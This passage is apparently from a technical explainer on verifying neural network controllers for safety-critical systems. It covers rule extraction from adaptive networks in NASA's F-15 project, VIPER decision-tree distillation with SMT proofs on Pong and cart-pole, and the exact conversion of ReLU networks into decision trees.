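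Readable rules make the hazard analysis possible. In one standard technique, engineers consider each function of a system and work out what would happen if it failed or gave a wrong result. They can do this for a rule such as "if the turbine is hot, set the fuel flow to 60%", because it refers to things in the engine, but they can't usefully do it for one weight among hundreds in a neural network.

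The results came from a simulation tool and a model of the engine. A simulation can show that the controller adapts to the kinds of wear the modellers included, but not that a real engine wears the same way or that a worn engine is safe at the limits the engineers chose. If the constraints work as in the invented example, the claim that learning never breaks them follows from the arithmetic alone, but the claims about adaptation and cost depend on the simulation.

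The 2007 paper says that the SCANN "allows certified learning and generalisation for high criticality roles". This claim is about the kind of argument the design supports, and does not mean that a regulator has approved it.

### Rules from NASA's adaptive network

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control project started instead with an existing network. According to SpaceNews, the project aimed to produce software that could help a crew land an aircraft safely after a major failure or combat damage. The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 with two kinds of network. One was trained in advance and did not change in flight. It estimated the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, numbers that describe how strongly the aircraft responds to, for example, a change in its angle to the oncoming air. The other learned during flight to account for changes such as a failed actuator. According to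 the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, the control law computed its settings from the derivatives, so a bad estimate could affect how the aircraft flew.

The learning network was a dynamic cell structure, another type of self-organising map. Each unit is a point in the space of inputs, and the inputs nearest to a unit form its cell. When an input *v* arrives, the network finds the nearest unit *w*. To learn from *v*, it moves *w* by ε(*v* − *w*), a fraction ε of the way towards *v*. It also moves the neighbouring units and can add new ones.

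Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004), in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks Used in a Safety Critical Application*, turned each cell into a rule:

1. They recorded which unit was nearest to each training input.
2. They collected the inputs that belonged to the same unit.
3. For each variable, they took the smallest and largest values among those inputs as the limits of the rule's condition.
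4. They stated the rule's conclusion as a category or, for a continuous output, as another range.

They applied this to data from an F-15 simulator, with seven input variables and 26 outputs divided among five networks. One of the resulting rules covers Mach numbers from 0.739 to 0.774, a band of altitudes about 960 units wide and narrow ranges of two angles. For these inputs, the rule gives a range of 0.346 to 0.409 for one derivative of the pitching moment, the force that turns the nose up or down.

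Reviewers could compare such rules with the project's requirements documents. A rule that covered inputs outside the permitted ranges indicated a problem. Darrah and colleagues give the example of a network whose first units start at zero, which can extend its cells beyond the aircraft's flight conditions. Mach number and altitude should never be zero in normal operation, so a rule that includes zero is worth checking. Reviewers could also compare neighbouring rules to see whether the derivatives changed smoothly, and look for signs that a simulated failure had pushed learning into unexpected conditions.

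These checks can find faults, but the rules don't match the network closely enough to show that it has none. Darrah and colleagues also tested the method on a standard set of measurements of 150 iris flowers. The rules and the network disagreed on 18% of them, or about 27 flowers, even though the method had used the network's own units. This is partly because a cell can have slanted sides, while a rule made of ranges describes a box around the training inputs that fell in the cell. The boxes can overlap, and there can be gaps between them. For instance, none of the three flight rules printed in the paper applies at Mach 0.75 and an altitude of 19,900, but the network would still produce an output.

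The smoothness check has a similar weakness. Two of the printed rules share a range of Mach numbers, and the derivative lies between 0.406 and 0.478 in one rule and between 0.274 and 0.405 in the other. These ranges are consistent with a smooth change from one cell to the other, but also with a jump from 0.478 to 0.274. Telling which occurs requires running the network near the border between the cells.

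Taylor and Darrah (2005), in *Rule extraction as a formal method for the verification and validation of neural networks*, argue that rule extraction meets the basic definition of a formal method because it describes the software in formal logic. Rules that agree with the network 82% of the time do not meet the stricter standard of Urban and Miné, who require soundness. Elsarrar (2019), in *Rule Extraction and Insertion to Improve the Performance of a Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Network*, a dissertation that Darrah supervised, describes a second algorithm from the same research whose rules always agree with the trained network but are hard for people to understand. A proof about those rules would apply to the network, and reviewers could still read the simpler rules from the first algorithm.

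Each set of rules describes the network only as it was when the rules were extracted. Darrah and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction to follow how the network changes. This works between flights, but during a flight the network can change its output before anyone has read the new rules. The York approach is stronger for G3 because its limits are in place before learning starts. The NASA approach, however, needs no redesign and could be applied to a network that has already been flight-tested.

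### What the constraints cost

Kurd and Kelly acknowledge that, to make a safety argument possible, engineers may have to restrict the network so much that it loses the performance for which they chose it. Their example is to allow learning during development but forbid it after deployment. This makes G3 much easier to argue, since a fixed network cannot forget. But it also prevents the controller from adapting to a worn engine or a jammed control surface, which was why both projects used a learning network.

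A limit on learning is a milder restriction. In the invented engine controller, the ceiling has no effect until the engine is so worn that the "hot" rule would rise above 70%. If the right value based on the data is then 78%, the engine gets about a tenth less fuel than it needs for the requested thrust. The loss of performance therefore depends on how cautious the hazard analysis was. An engineer who is unsure whether the danger begins at 70% or 80% will choose 70%, and better knowledge of the engine would recover some of the loss.

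Darrah and colleagues identify a different drawback, which is that readable rules can be less accurate. They wanted rules that followed the true shape of each cell, but warn that an explicit description of those shapes could be no easier to understand than the network's own weights. Less accurate rules weaken the evidence but don't affect how the aircraft flies, because the network itself is unchanged.

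A small, readable network does not always perform worse than a larger one. Elsarrar trained dynamic cell structures of different sizes to predict whether a forest fire would occur. A network with 4 cells was right in 72.1% of cases, compared with 73.5% for one with 12 cells and 67.6% for one with 16. Predicting forest fires is very different from flight control, and differences of a few percentage points on a data set of 517 records may be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason to test whether a smaller network is less accurate instead of assuming that it is.

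### What became of this work

A later paper from the York group, *Establishing a framework for dynamic risk management in 'intelligent' aero-engine control* (Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, 2009), points out that the limits from the original safety analysis may no longer be valid if the operating context changes in ways nobody predicted. In the invented example, a damaged turbine might overheat at 65%, so a controller that stays within its 70% ceiling would still be dangerous. The paper proposes a framework that manages risk while the engine is running. This addresses a real gap, but the safety case then has to justify the software that revises the limits as well as the network.

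NASA continued its flights, and *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that in 2006 a neural network learned in real time aboard the test aircraft while the flight control system simulated aerodynamic failures. The verification research appeared mostly in books and guidance. Taylor edited a volume on methods, and *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007) supplements a general standard for checking software. A later chapter, *Rule Extraction to Understand Changes in an Adaptive System*, still describes a practical extraction tool as the goal of the research.

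Elsarrar's dissertation combined the two lines of research. He applied the York idea to the dynamic cell structure, putting expert rules into the network before training and extracting them again afterwards. Starting with expert rules could make the network more accurate, but his data covered irises, forest fires and social science, not aircraft or engines.

Adaptive software remained rare in aviation. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on how to assure such software describes it as an active research topic with limited use to date. More generally, *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems* (Hessami and Sutherland, 2019) reported that proving neural network systems acceptably safe was still considered impossible in the state of the art. Solvers could by then prove individual properties of some networks, but the top goal, G1, requires much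 more than that.

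## A decision tree that replaces the network: VIPER

VIPER is a method for training a decision tree to replace a neural network. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) train a network to control a system, train a tree to imitate the network, and then prove properties of the tree. The proofs apply to the controller in use as long as engineers install the tree instead of the network.

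The networks are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A program acts in a simulator, receives a reward at each step and adjusts the network to increase the total reward. The trained network is a policy, a function from the state of a system to an action. In cart-pole, a standard exercise, the state is the position and speed of a cart and the angle and angular speed of a pole balanced on it. The policy pushes the cart left or right and earns a point for every step until the pole falls.

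### How VIPER trains a tree

A decision tree often fails to copy a network's policy when it is fitted only to states and actions recorded while the network was in control. For example, if the network always keeps a car in the middle of its lane, the recordings contain no examples of steering back from the edge. The tree's small errors then make the car drift towards the edge, where the tree has no suitable rule.

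An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, deals with this by letting the tree control the system and recording what the network would have done in each state. VIPER adds a weighting to this procedure:

1. Run the current tree in the simulator several times and record the states it visits. In the first round, the network is in control because there is no tree yet.
2. Label each state with the network's action and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
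3. Give each state a weight based on how much the worst possible action would cost there.
4. Draw a new training set from all the examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight.
5. Fit a decision tree to this training set with CART, a standard tree learner.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

The weights come from the network's Q-function. Q(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the network from then on. The weight of a state is

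weight(*s*) = Q(*s*, network's action) − min Q(*s*, *a*)

where the minimum is over all actions. Suppose a policy controls the paddle in a game of Pong. While the ball is flying away from the paddle, the best action might be worth 100 points and the worst 99, so the state has a weight of 1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the best action might still be worth 100 but the worst only 5. That state has a weight of 95, and VIPER is 95 times as likely to draw it for training.

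For networks that output a probability for each action and have no Q-function, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability in place of the Q-value. A state then has a high weight if the network gives at least one action a probability near zero.

### Why average agreement is a poor guide

In a control task, one wrong action can forfeit all later reward, while hundreds of others make no difference. Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme example with *T* steps. One policy disagrees with the network on only a fraction of steps of order 1/*T*, yet receives no reward. Another disagrees much more often but comes within one point of the maximum reward. The first policy therefore has higher fidelity despite being worse, while the weighted error ranks the two correctly.

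They also prove a bound on how much reward the copy can lose compared with the network. With the weighted error, the bound grows in proportion to *T*. The older bound for DAGGER can grow with *T*², because it assumes that every mistake may lose as much reward as the worst one. The new proof requires a type of error function that decision trees do not have, so it covers only a related algorithm, and the evidence for VIPER itself is experimental.

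On Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the weighting made the trees much smaller. The table gives the number of nodes in the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | VIPER | DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The weights also partly correct TREPAN's neglect of rare situations, because they depend on how much reward a mistake would lose. But VIPER can only weight states that came up in the simulator. If no run put a stationary car 12 metres from an obstacle, that state would not be in the training set. A hazard that the reward leaves out also has no effect on the weights.

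### How far an input can move before the action changes

Robustness is one property that Bastani and colleagues check. A policy is ε-robust at a state if its action stays the same whenever each input changes by at most ε. This matters when sensors are slightly wrong, and checking it requires no model of how the system moves.

Take a tree with two inputs. If *x*₁ is at most 3, the action is A when *x*₂ is at most 4 and B otherwise. If *x*₁ exceeds 3, the action is C. At the point (1, 4.5) the action is B, and two leaves have a different action:

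- To reach leaf A, *x*₂ has to fall from 4.5 to 4, and *x*₁ can stay where it is. The distance is 0.5.
- To reach leaf C, *x*₁ has to rise from 1 to just above 3. The distance is 2.

The nearest different leaf is 0.5 away, so the action remains B as long as each input changes by less than 0.5.

For a general tree, the program solves a small optimisation problem for each leaf with a different action, finding the smallest ε such that some point within ε of the original state passes every test on the path to that leaf. The answer for the whole tree is the smallest of these distances. The paper writes the single-leaf problem as a maximum, which must be a mistake, because a larger ε only loosens the constraints and the maximum would be infinite.

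Bastani and colleagues measured the robustness of the 769-node Atari Pong tree at five random states. Each measurement took under 3 seconds, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. They also ran the network verifier Reluplex at the same states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds at four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

The difference in speed is large, but the two programs analysed different controllers. The network that VIPER copied takes images as input, so Bastani and colleagues trained another network for Reluplex that takes the same seven numbers as the tree. The comparison is also from 2018, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes a wide range of later methods for trained networks, some of which give guarantees over many steps or list all the unsafe regions.

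Robustness is a limited property, since even a tree that always accelerates is robust everywhere. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, point out that safety engineers typically need requirements richer than robustness and a permitted range of outputs. The Pong result also doesn't cover the software that turns the screen image into the tree's seven inputs.

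### Proving that a tree never loses at toy Pong

To prove that a controller avoids a bad outcome, an engineer also needs a model of the system it controls. Nobody had such a model for Atari Pong, so Bastani and colleagues wrote a simpler version in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball bounces off the walls and the paddle without losing speed, and the player loses if the paddle misses the ball at the bottom. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that achieved the maximum reward.

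The property to prove was that a ball starting anywhere in the upper half of the screen returns to the upper half within 40 steps. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for a trip down and up. If the property holds, the player never loses, however long the game lasts, because the property applies again each time the ball returns to the upper half.

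The ball's motion is linear between bounces, and the tree's action is constant within each leaf, so the game and the controller together are piecewise linear. This let Bastani and colleagues write 40 steps of play as one formula. They gave its negation to Z3, an SMT solver, which found a counterexample that the test games had not revealed. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it.

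They found two repairs. One adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree went wrong, and the other makes the paddle one unit longer. With either change, Z3 proved that no counterexample remained, and every check took less than about 5 seconds.

The second repair changes the game instead of the controller. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), one reviewer asked why this was better than changing the policy. For a real machine, the answer depends on the hardware. Engineers can legitimately make a car's controller safe by fitting stronger brakes, but they can't widen the road. A person could edit the tree because they could find the faulty rule, which would be much harder to do in a network's weights.

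Another reviewer noticed a mistake in the printed formula. For each linear piece of the game, the formula has a rule of the form "if the state is in this piece, the next state is the following". The paper joins these rules with "or", so the whole formula is true whenever the state lies outside at least one piece. It would then put no limit on the ball's motion, and Z3 would always find a false counterexample. Safe RL Team's *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, an online article that reproduces the experiment, confirms that the rules have to be joined with "and". Since Z3 found no counterexample for the repaired controllers, the mistake was probably in the paper but not in the code.

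The reproduction also shows how much the proof depends on the model of the game. The paper does not give the paddle's speed. The article's author found that no controller can catch every ball if the paddle moves one unit per step, and that it needs a speed of at least 1.5. With the speed settled, checking a larger tree took 38 seconds on a laptop.

### Cart-pole, and what happened after step ten

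The cart-pole proofs rely on stronger simplifications. A tree with one test and two leaves earned a perfect reward over 200 steps. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays close to upright from any starting state in a small region. But the proof covers only the first 10 steps and replaces the true equations of motion with a linear approximation. Bastani and colleagues consider the approximation good while the pole is nearly upright, but they do not bound its error.

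They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at its goal from any nearby state. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay up. They therefore trained another tree to imitate a classical controller, computed from the equations of motion, instead of the network. They proved that this tree was stable in a small region around the goal, using a more accurate approximation of the motion. The proof took 3.9 seconds.

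In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) examined what happens after step 10. They used VIPER to extract 21 new cart-pole trees and tried to prove that each keeps the pole up and the cart on its track for 200 steps. This is closed-loop verification, which proves a property of the controller together with the system it controls, over many time steps.

Their program starts with a box that contains every allowed starting state and follows it through time. Suppose the three-leaf tree controls the toy car, and a box covers distances from 19 to 21 metres and speeds from 10 to 11 metres per second. At these speeds, the tree accelerates only above 20 metres. The program therefore cuts the box at 20 metres, works out where the tree's action takes each part, and draws a new box around each result. It then does the same with the new boxes. The boxes can be slightly too large, so the program may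 raise a false alarm, but if no box ever touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe in the model.

None of the 21 trees passed. For 20 of them, König and colleagues found starting states from which the controller fails before step 200, so these results were not false alarms. The three trees with near-perfect average rewards were all provably safe for the first 10 steps. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a one in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

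The result shows that 10 safe steps are weak evidence about the next 190. It does not contradict the original proof, and these trees were not the ones from 2018. Toy Pong did not have this problem because its 40-step argument can be repeated forever. Bastani and colleagues suggest looking for a similar argument for cart-pole.

### Larger tasks need larger trees

In Half-cheetah, a harder task, the policy has to make a simulated two-legged robot run. VIPER's tree needed 9,757 nodes to earn a reward of 4,014, while the network earned 4,189. The tree is too large for anyone to read in full, and Bastani and colleagues report no proof about it.

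Smaller trees seem to do much worse on some tasks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) limits its trees to 1,024 leaves, about a fifth as many as VIPER's half-cheetah tree. These trees performed about as well as the networks on most tasks, but earned much lower rewards on half-cheetah and a similar walking task. The paper suggests the limit on leaves is probably why.

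Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani doubt that single trees are enough for non-trivial problems, so they verify ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees. Their tool was practical for up to 25 trees when the data had few input variables. An ensemble can represent more complicated behaviour with shallow trees, but a person can no longer find the rule for a given state by following a single path.

### When a proof about the tree covers the network

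If the network stays in control, the proof about the tree must also hold for the network. For a policy that chooses among discrete actions, the tree and the network must agree on every relevant input. The relevant inputs depend on the property. For "never accelerate within 10 metres", they are all inputs with *d* ≤ 10. For a property over many steps, they are all the states the system can reach with the tree in control. If the network chooses the same action as the tree in each of those states, the two controllers produce identical runs.

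The toy car shows why a tree's overall fidelity does not determine whether its proofs also hold for the network. Neither the three-leaf tree nor the network accelerates at 10 metres or less, so the tree's proof for 10 metres also holds for the network. The tree's proof for 12 metres does not, although the tree's overall fidelity is the same in both cases.

However, showing that the two agree up to 10 metres required a proof about the network. In general, an engineer would have to use a solver to check, for each leaf of the tree, whether the network's action ever differs from the leaf's action within that leaf's box. This may still be worthwhile for a property over many steps, because each check covers only one step. A simple rule about single inputs is easier to prove directly for the network.

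A tree and a network with continuous outputs will rarely agree exactly, but a safety proof for the tree also covers the network if a proven bound on the difference between their outputs is smaller than the tree's safety margin. Suppose an engine's fuel flow must stay below 70%, and an engineer has proved that the tree never sets it above 65%, which leaves a margin of 5 percentage points. If the network's output never differs from the tree's by more than 3 points, the network never sets the flow above 68%. An average difference of 3 points on test data would not be enough, since the difference could be 10 points on some input.

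Small differences can also accumulate over many steps, because each one changes the state in which the next action is taken. The engineer can allow for this by proving that the tree remains safe even if its output shifts by up to 3 points at every step. The network is then one of these shifted versions of the tree, so the proof covers it.

Counterexamples do not automatically transfer from the tree to the network either. Bastani and colleagues report in a footnote that the starting position from which their toy Pong tree lost was not a counterexample for the original network, and that they had no way of knowing whether the network had others. The proof for the repaired tree does not rule them out, because the repair deliberately made the tree differ from the network.

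Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to transfer verification results from decision trees to the neural networks they imitate. The networks control five simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a grid for targets. The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of decisions. Analysis of the trees gave a collision probability of 0.3% per flight, below the limit of 1%.

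They also derive a worst-case bound for the networks. If the tree and the network disagree on a fraction ε of decisions, and a flight lasts *H* steps, the network's collision probability is at most the tree's plus *H* × ε. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the added term is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the bound is uninformative here, since a probability can never exceed 1. To guarantee a collision probability below 1%, the tree and the network would have to disagree on fewer than about one decision in 29,000.

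Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated 10,000 flights with the networks in control and found a collision probability of 0.2%. This is reasonable evidence that the networks are safe in the simulated setting, but it comes from testing the networks and doesn't depend on the trees. The trees were more useful for locating the disagreements. Only 7% of these occurred when drones were close to colliding, which may explain why the two collision figures were so similar.

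### Trees trained without a network to copy

If the tree will replace the network anyway, engineers may not need the network. The best small tree often follows a different strategy from the best policy. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot in a slippery maze. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, but a tree needs a depth of four to represent it. A tree of depth two can reach the exit in 13.3 steps by taking a different route. A learner that imitates the best policy would try to reproduce the route that needs the deeper tree.

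The program dtPaynt searches for the best tree of a given depth when the system has a finite number of states and a known model. It first computes the best policy for a family of trees, ignoring the depth limit. If even that policy is worse than the best tree found so far, the program discards the family. Otherwise, an SMT solver checks whether a tree of the permitted depth can represent the policy. If none can, the program splits the family in two and repeats the process on each part.

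Given enough time, this search is certain to find the best tree. In most of the experiments, it reached the 20-minute limit before finishing, so the trees it returned were good but not proven to be the best. Andriushchenko and colleagues also used dtPaynt to shrink existing trees. For a model with 1.5 million states, they reduced a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of its performance.

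Systems with continuous states need a different approach. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) train a tree by the same trial-and-error method as a network. This is difficult because a slight change to a threshold usually leaves every action unchanged, which gives no indication of which way to adjust the threshold. Their method, SYMPOL, chooses actions with ordinary yes-or-no tests but calculates the adjustments as if each answer changed gradually from no to yes. Unlike a soft decision tree, the tree remains an ordinary one throughout training.

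The table compares average rewards, where higher is better. The copied trees have a depth of up to eight and come from a simplified version of VIPER. Marton and colleagues found that this version performs about as well as VIPER for small trees.

| Task | Tree trained directly | Tree copied from a network | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Mountain car | 94 | 96 | 95 |
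| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

Direct training produced much better trees than copying on the last two tasks, and smaller trees overall, averaging about 50 nodes compared with 292. *SPOT* (2025) presents another method of direct training and also cites evidence that direct training can beat imitation when tree depth is limited. But on the lunar lander task the network performed far better than every tree, so an engineer who insisted on a small tree would get a much worse controller.

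Marton and colleagues found a fault in one agent by reading its small decision tree. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and during training the goal was always in the same corner. The agent succeeded every time, but they saw from the tree that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree solved the task. Policies trained by other methods had the same fault, but finding it in a network would have required a test with the goal in a new place.

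König and colleagues combine direct training with verification. When their program fails to prove a tree safe, it traces the unsafe boxes back to earlier states, and half of the next training runs start from those states. They tested this on mountain car, where a car has to roll back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The property was that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every starting position. None of the original trees met it, but after at most five rounds of further training the program proved it in 53 of 60 runs. Further training without the traced states succeeded in 46 of 60, so much of the improvement came from training and checking repeatedly.

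Cart-pole was harder. The average number of provably safe steps rose from 64 to at least 93, but no tree reached 200, mainly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average reward also fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues think this is probably because the further training stopped each run at step 200, while the reward is measured over 500 steps.

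## A decision tree exactly equivalent to the network

Farooq and Iqbal's bound for their drones was too loose to use because the trees and the networks sometimes disagreed. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by converting a trained network into a tree that picks the same action for every input. They verify the tree and leave the network in control.

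The method applies to ReLU networks that choose from a fixed list of actions. Each network has one output per action, and the controller takes the action with the largest output.

### Why a tree can match the network everywhere

A unit in the first hidden layer is active if a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant, is positive, which is a yes-or-no test. Once all the first-layer tests are answered, each of these units outputs either its weighted sum or zero. A second-layer unit combines these outputs into another weighted sum of the inputs, so whether it is active is another test of the same type. The argument repeats up to the output layer. Finding the larger of two outputs also takes one such test, on the sign of their difference.

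The calculation amounts to a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests in which later tests depend on earlier answers. Researchers call it an oblique tree because a test such as *d* > 2*v* splits the input space along a slanted line, whereas an ordinary test such as *d* < 20 splits it along a line parallel to an axis.

The toy car's decision is a choice between two outputs, *a* for "accelerate" and 0 for "do not accelerate". Its exact tree has five leaves:

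- if *d* < 20, *d* > 2*v* and *d* > *v* + 10, accelerate;
- if *d* < 20, *d* > 2*v* and *d* ≤ *v* + 10, do not accelerate;
- if *d* < 20 and *d* ≤ 2*v*, do not accelerate;
- if *d* ≥ 20 and *d* > 2*v*, accelerate;
- if *d* ≥ 20 and *d* ≤ 2*v*, do not accelerate.

The three-leaf surrogate did not show that a stationary car accelerates towards an obstacle 12 metres away. This fault is visible in the first rule of the exact tree, since 12 is below 20, above 0 and above 10.

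### Three rules for building the tree

The conversion program starts with a single node that all inputs reach and works downwards. At each node, it uses the first of these rules that applies:

1. If a unit is active for some of the inputs that reach the node and inactive for others, split the node on that unit. The program takes the earliest such unit, so that it already knows the state of every unit in the layers before.
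2. If no unit can split the node, but two different outputs can each be the largest, split on the difference between those outputs.
3. Otherwise the same output is largest for every input that reaches the node, so make it a leaf with that action.

The program checks whether any input could reach a new branch by solving a linear program, a standard problem with fast solution methods. Here it only has to determine whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. If the toy network had a third unit that was active when the obstacle was more than 40 metres away, the three units would have eight on-off combinations. Two of these would require the obstacle to be both nearer than 20 metres and farther than 40, so the program would never create those two branches.

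The resulting tree makes all-or-nothing choices, although Chang and colleagues call it a soft decision tree. Each node applies the S-shaped function σ to its weighted sum and checks whether the result exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the sum is positive. Each leaf gives one action a score of 1 and the others 0.

The worked example is a network with inputs *x*₀ and *x*₁, one hidden unit and three outputs. The hidden unit computes *z* = ReLU(*x*₁) and does not use *x*₀. The three outputs are 0.001, 0 and *z*.

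At the top of the tree, the hidden unit is inactive if *x*₁ ≤ 0 and active if *x*₁ > 0. Both are possible, so the program splits there. On the inactive side, the outputs are 0.001, 0 and 0. The first is always the largest, which makes this node a leaf with action 1. On the active side, the outputs are 0.001, 0 and *x*₁. No unit is left to split on, but either the first output or the third can be the largest, so the program splits at *x*₁ = 0.001. Ties go to the lower-numbered action. The finished tree has three leaves:

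| Inputs | Outputs | Action |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ ≤ 0 | 0.001, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0 < *x*₁ ≤ 0.001 | 0.001, 0, *x*₁ | 1 |
| *x*₁ > 0.001 | 0.001, 0, *x*₁ | 3 |

In MountainCar, one of the two control tasks in the paper, the inputs are the car's position and velocity, and the actions are to push left, do nothing or push right. This network would push the car in the direction it is already moving, which is a sensible way to rock it up a hill. An exact tree need not be the smallest one. Here, two leaves have the same action, and a tree with the single test *x*₁ > 0.001 would always choose the same action as this one.

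### The formulas for the network and the tree

To verify the example network, an engineer has to describe the hidden unit to the solver. With *u* for the chosen action, the formula requires all of the following:

- *z* ≥ *x*₁ and *z* ≥ 0;
- *z* = 0 or *z* = *x*₁;
- *u* = 3 or *z* ≤ 0.001;
- *u* = 1 or *z* > 0.001.

The formula for the tree is shorter:

- *u* = 3 or *x*₁ ≤ 0.001;
- *u* = 1 or *x*₁ > 0.001.

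The tree's formula contains only the inputs and the action, without the variable *z* or the either-or statement that defined it. This makes little difference with one hidden unit, but a network with 64 hidden units needs 64 such variables and 64 such statements, and a proof over 40 time steps needs a copy of them for every step, or 2,560 of each. The tree's formula does, however, need conditions for every leaf.

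The case distinctions remain after the conversion, but the conversion works out only once which combinations of active units are possible, and every time step in the proof can reuse the result. A solver given the network's formula instead may have to rule out the same impossible combinations again at each step.

### How large the tree can get

The method is practical only if the tree is small enough to store. Chang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs and layers, the tree's size grows polynomially with the width of the hidden layers (the number of units in each). This is much better than the 2ⁿ combinations that *n* units could have in principle.

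The proof counts regions. Three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so three first-layer units with two inputs have at most seven on-off combinations, not eight. In general, *n* units with *k* inputs have at most C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*) combinations, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* units out of *n*. Each further layer can divide every existing region again, which multiplies the numbers. For *h* hidden layers of *n* units each and *m* outputs, the bound is

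leaves ≤ [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)]ʰ × 2ᵐ⁻¹

The toy car's network has two inputs, one layer of two units and two outputs, so its exact tree can have at most 4 × 2 = 8 leaves, and it has five.

When the layers are much wider than the number of inputs, the bound grows roughly as *n* to the power *k* × *h*, so both the number of inputs and the number of layers are in the exponent. The table gives the largest possible number of on-off combinations, without the factor for the outputs.

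| Inputs | One layer of 32 units | Two layers of 32 units | Two layers of 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | 279,841 | 4.3 million |
| 4 | 41,449 | 1.7 billion | 461 billion |
| 784 | 4.3 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Doubling the width of both layers multiplies the bound by about 15 with two inputs and by more than 250 with four. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, more than the number of units in each layer, so the bound is 2ⁿ for each layer and no longer excludes any combination.

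These figures are upper limits, and a trained network may have far fewer regions. But some small networks need enormous trees, even with a single input. For example, a layer of two units can compute 2·ReLU(*x*) − 4·ReLU(*x* − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the result into an identical layer produces two such peaks, a third layer produces four, and ten layers produce 512. If the controller brakes whenever the final result is above ½, its action changes 1,024 times between 0 and 1. Any tree that tests *x* against thresholds then needs at least 1,025 leaves to match this network of 20 units, and more than a million to match one of 40 units arranged in the same way.

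### Tests on MountainCar and CartPole

Chang and colleagues trained networks of several sizes for two simulated tasks and converted each to a decision tree in under 60 seconds. The program could leave out a larger proportion of branches for networks with more layers. Trees for CartPole, the cart-pole task from the VIPER experiments, grew faster than those for MountainCar, which the paper attributes to CartPole having four inputs and MountainCar only two.

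For MountainCar, the property to prove was that the car, starting at rest at a position between −0.11 and −0.1, reaches the top of the hill within a set number of steps. The solver cannot directly handle the cosine in the equations of motion, so the formula bounds the cosine between two straight lines, a condition the true motion always satisfies. For CartPole, the property was that the pole is within 12 degrees of upright at the end of the run.

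The first experiments used one-shot proofs, which put every time step into one formula. For MountainCar, the network had a single hidden unit and its tree had three leaves, as in the worked example. Within a limit of 60,000 seconds, or nearly 17 hours, the solver handled up to 38 steps for the network and 64 for the tree. Converting the network to a tree therefore allowed longer proofs, but not the 200 steps used in the other MountainCar tests. For CartPole, the solver reached the time limit for every controller beyond 10 steps.

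The larger speed-ups come from verifying one or two steps at a time and drawing a box around the reachable states after each stage, much as König and colleagues' program does. With the tree, verification was up to 21 times faster for MountainCar over 200 steps and up to 2 times faster for CartPole over 25 steps. The tree's advantage increased with the number of layers in the network.

Both speed-ups come from running a tree and a network on the same solver, which the research group built. The paper leaves wider comparisons with the best available verification tools to future work. The results show that the tree's formula is easier for this solver, but not that conversion is the fastest way to verify a network, since a specialised network verifier might close some of the gap.

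A later version of the paper also tests the conversion on an autonomous driving network for CarRacing, a simulated race track. It still reports faster verification only for MountainCar and CartPole.

Running the tree took longer when the original network had more layers, which is one reason to keep the network in control. However, the two are equivalent only in exact arithmetic. The tree combines weights from several layers into one test, so its rounding errors differ from the network's, and the two may output different actions for an input very close to a border between actions. An engineer can allow for this by proving that either action is safe in a narrow band around each border.

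### Whether neural networks are decision trees

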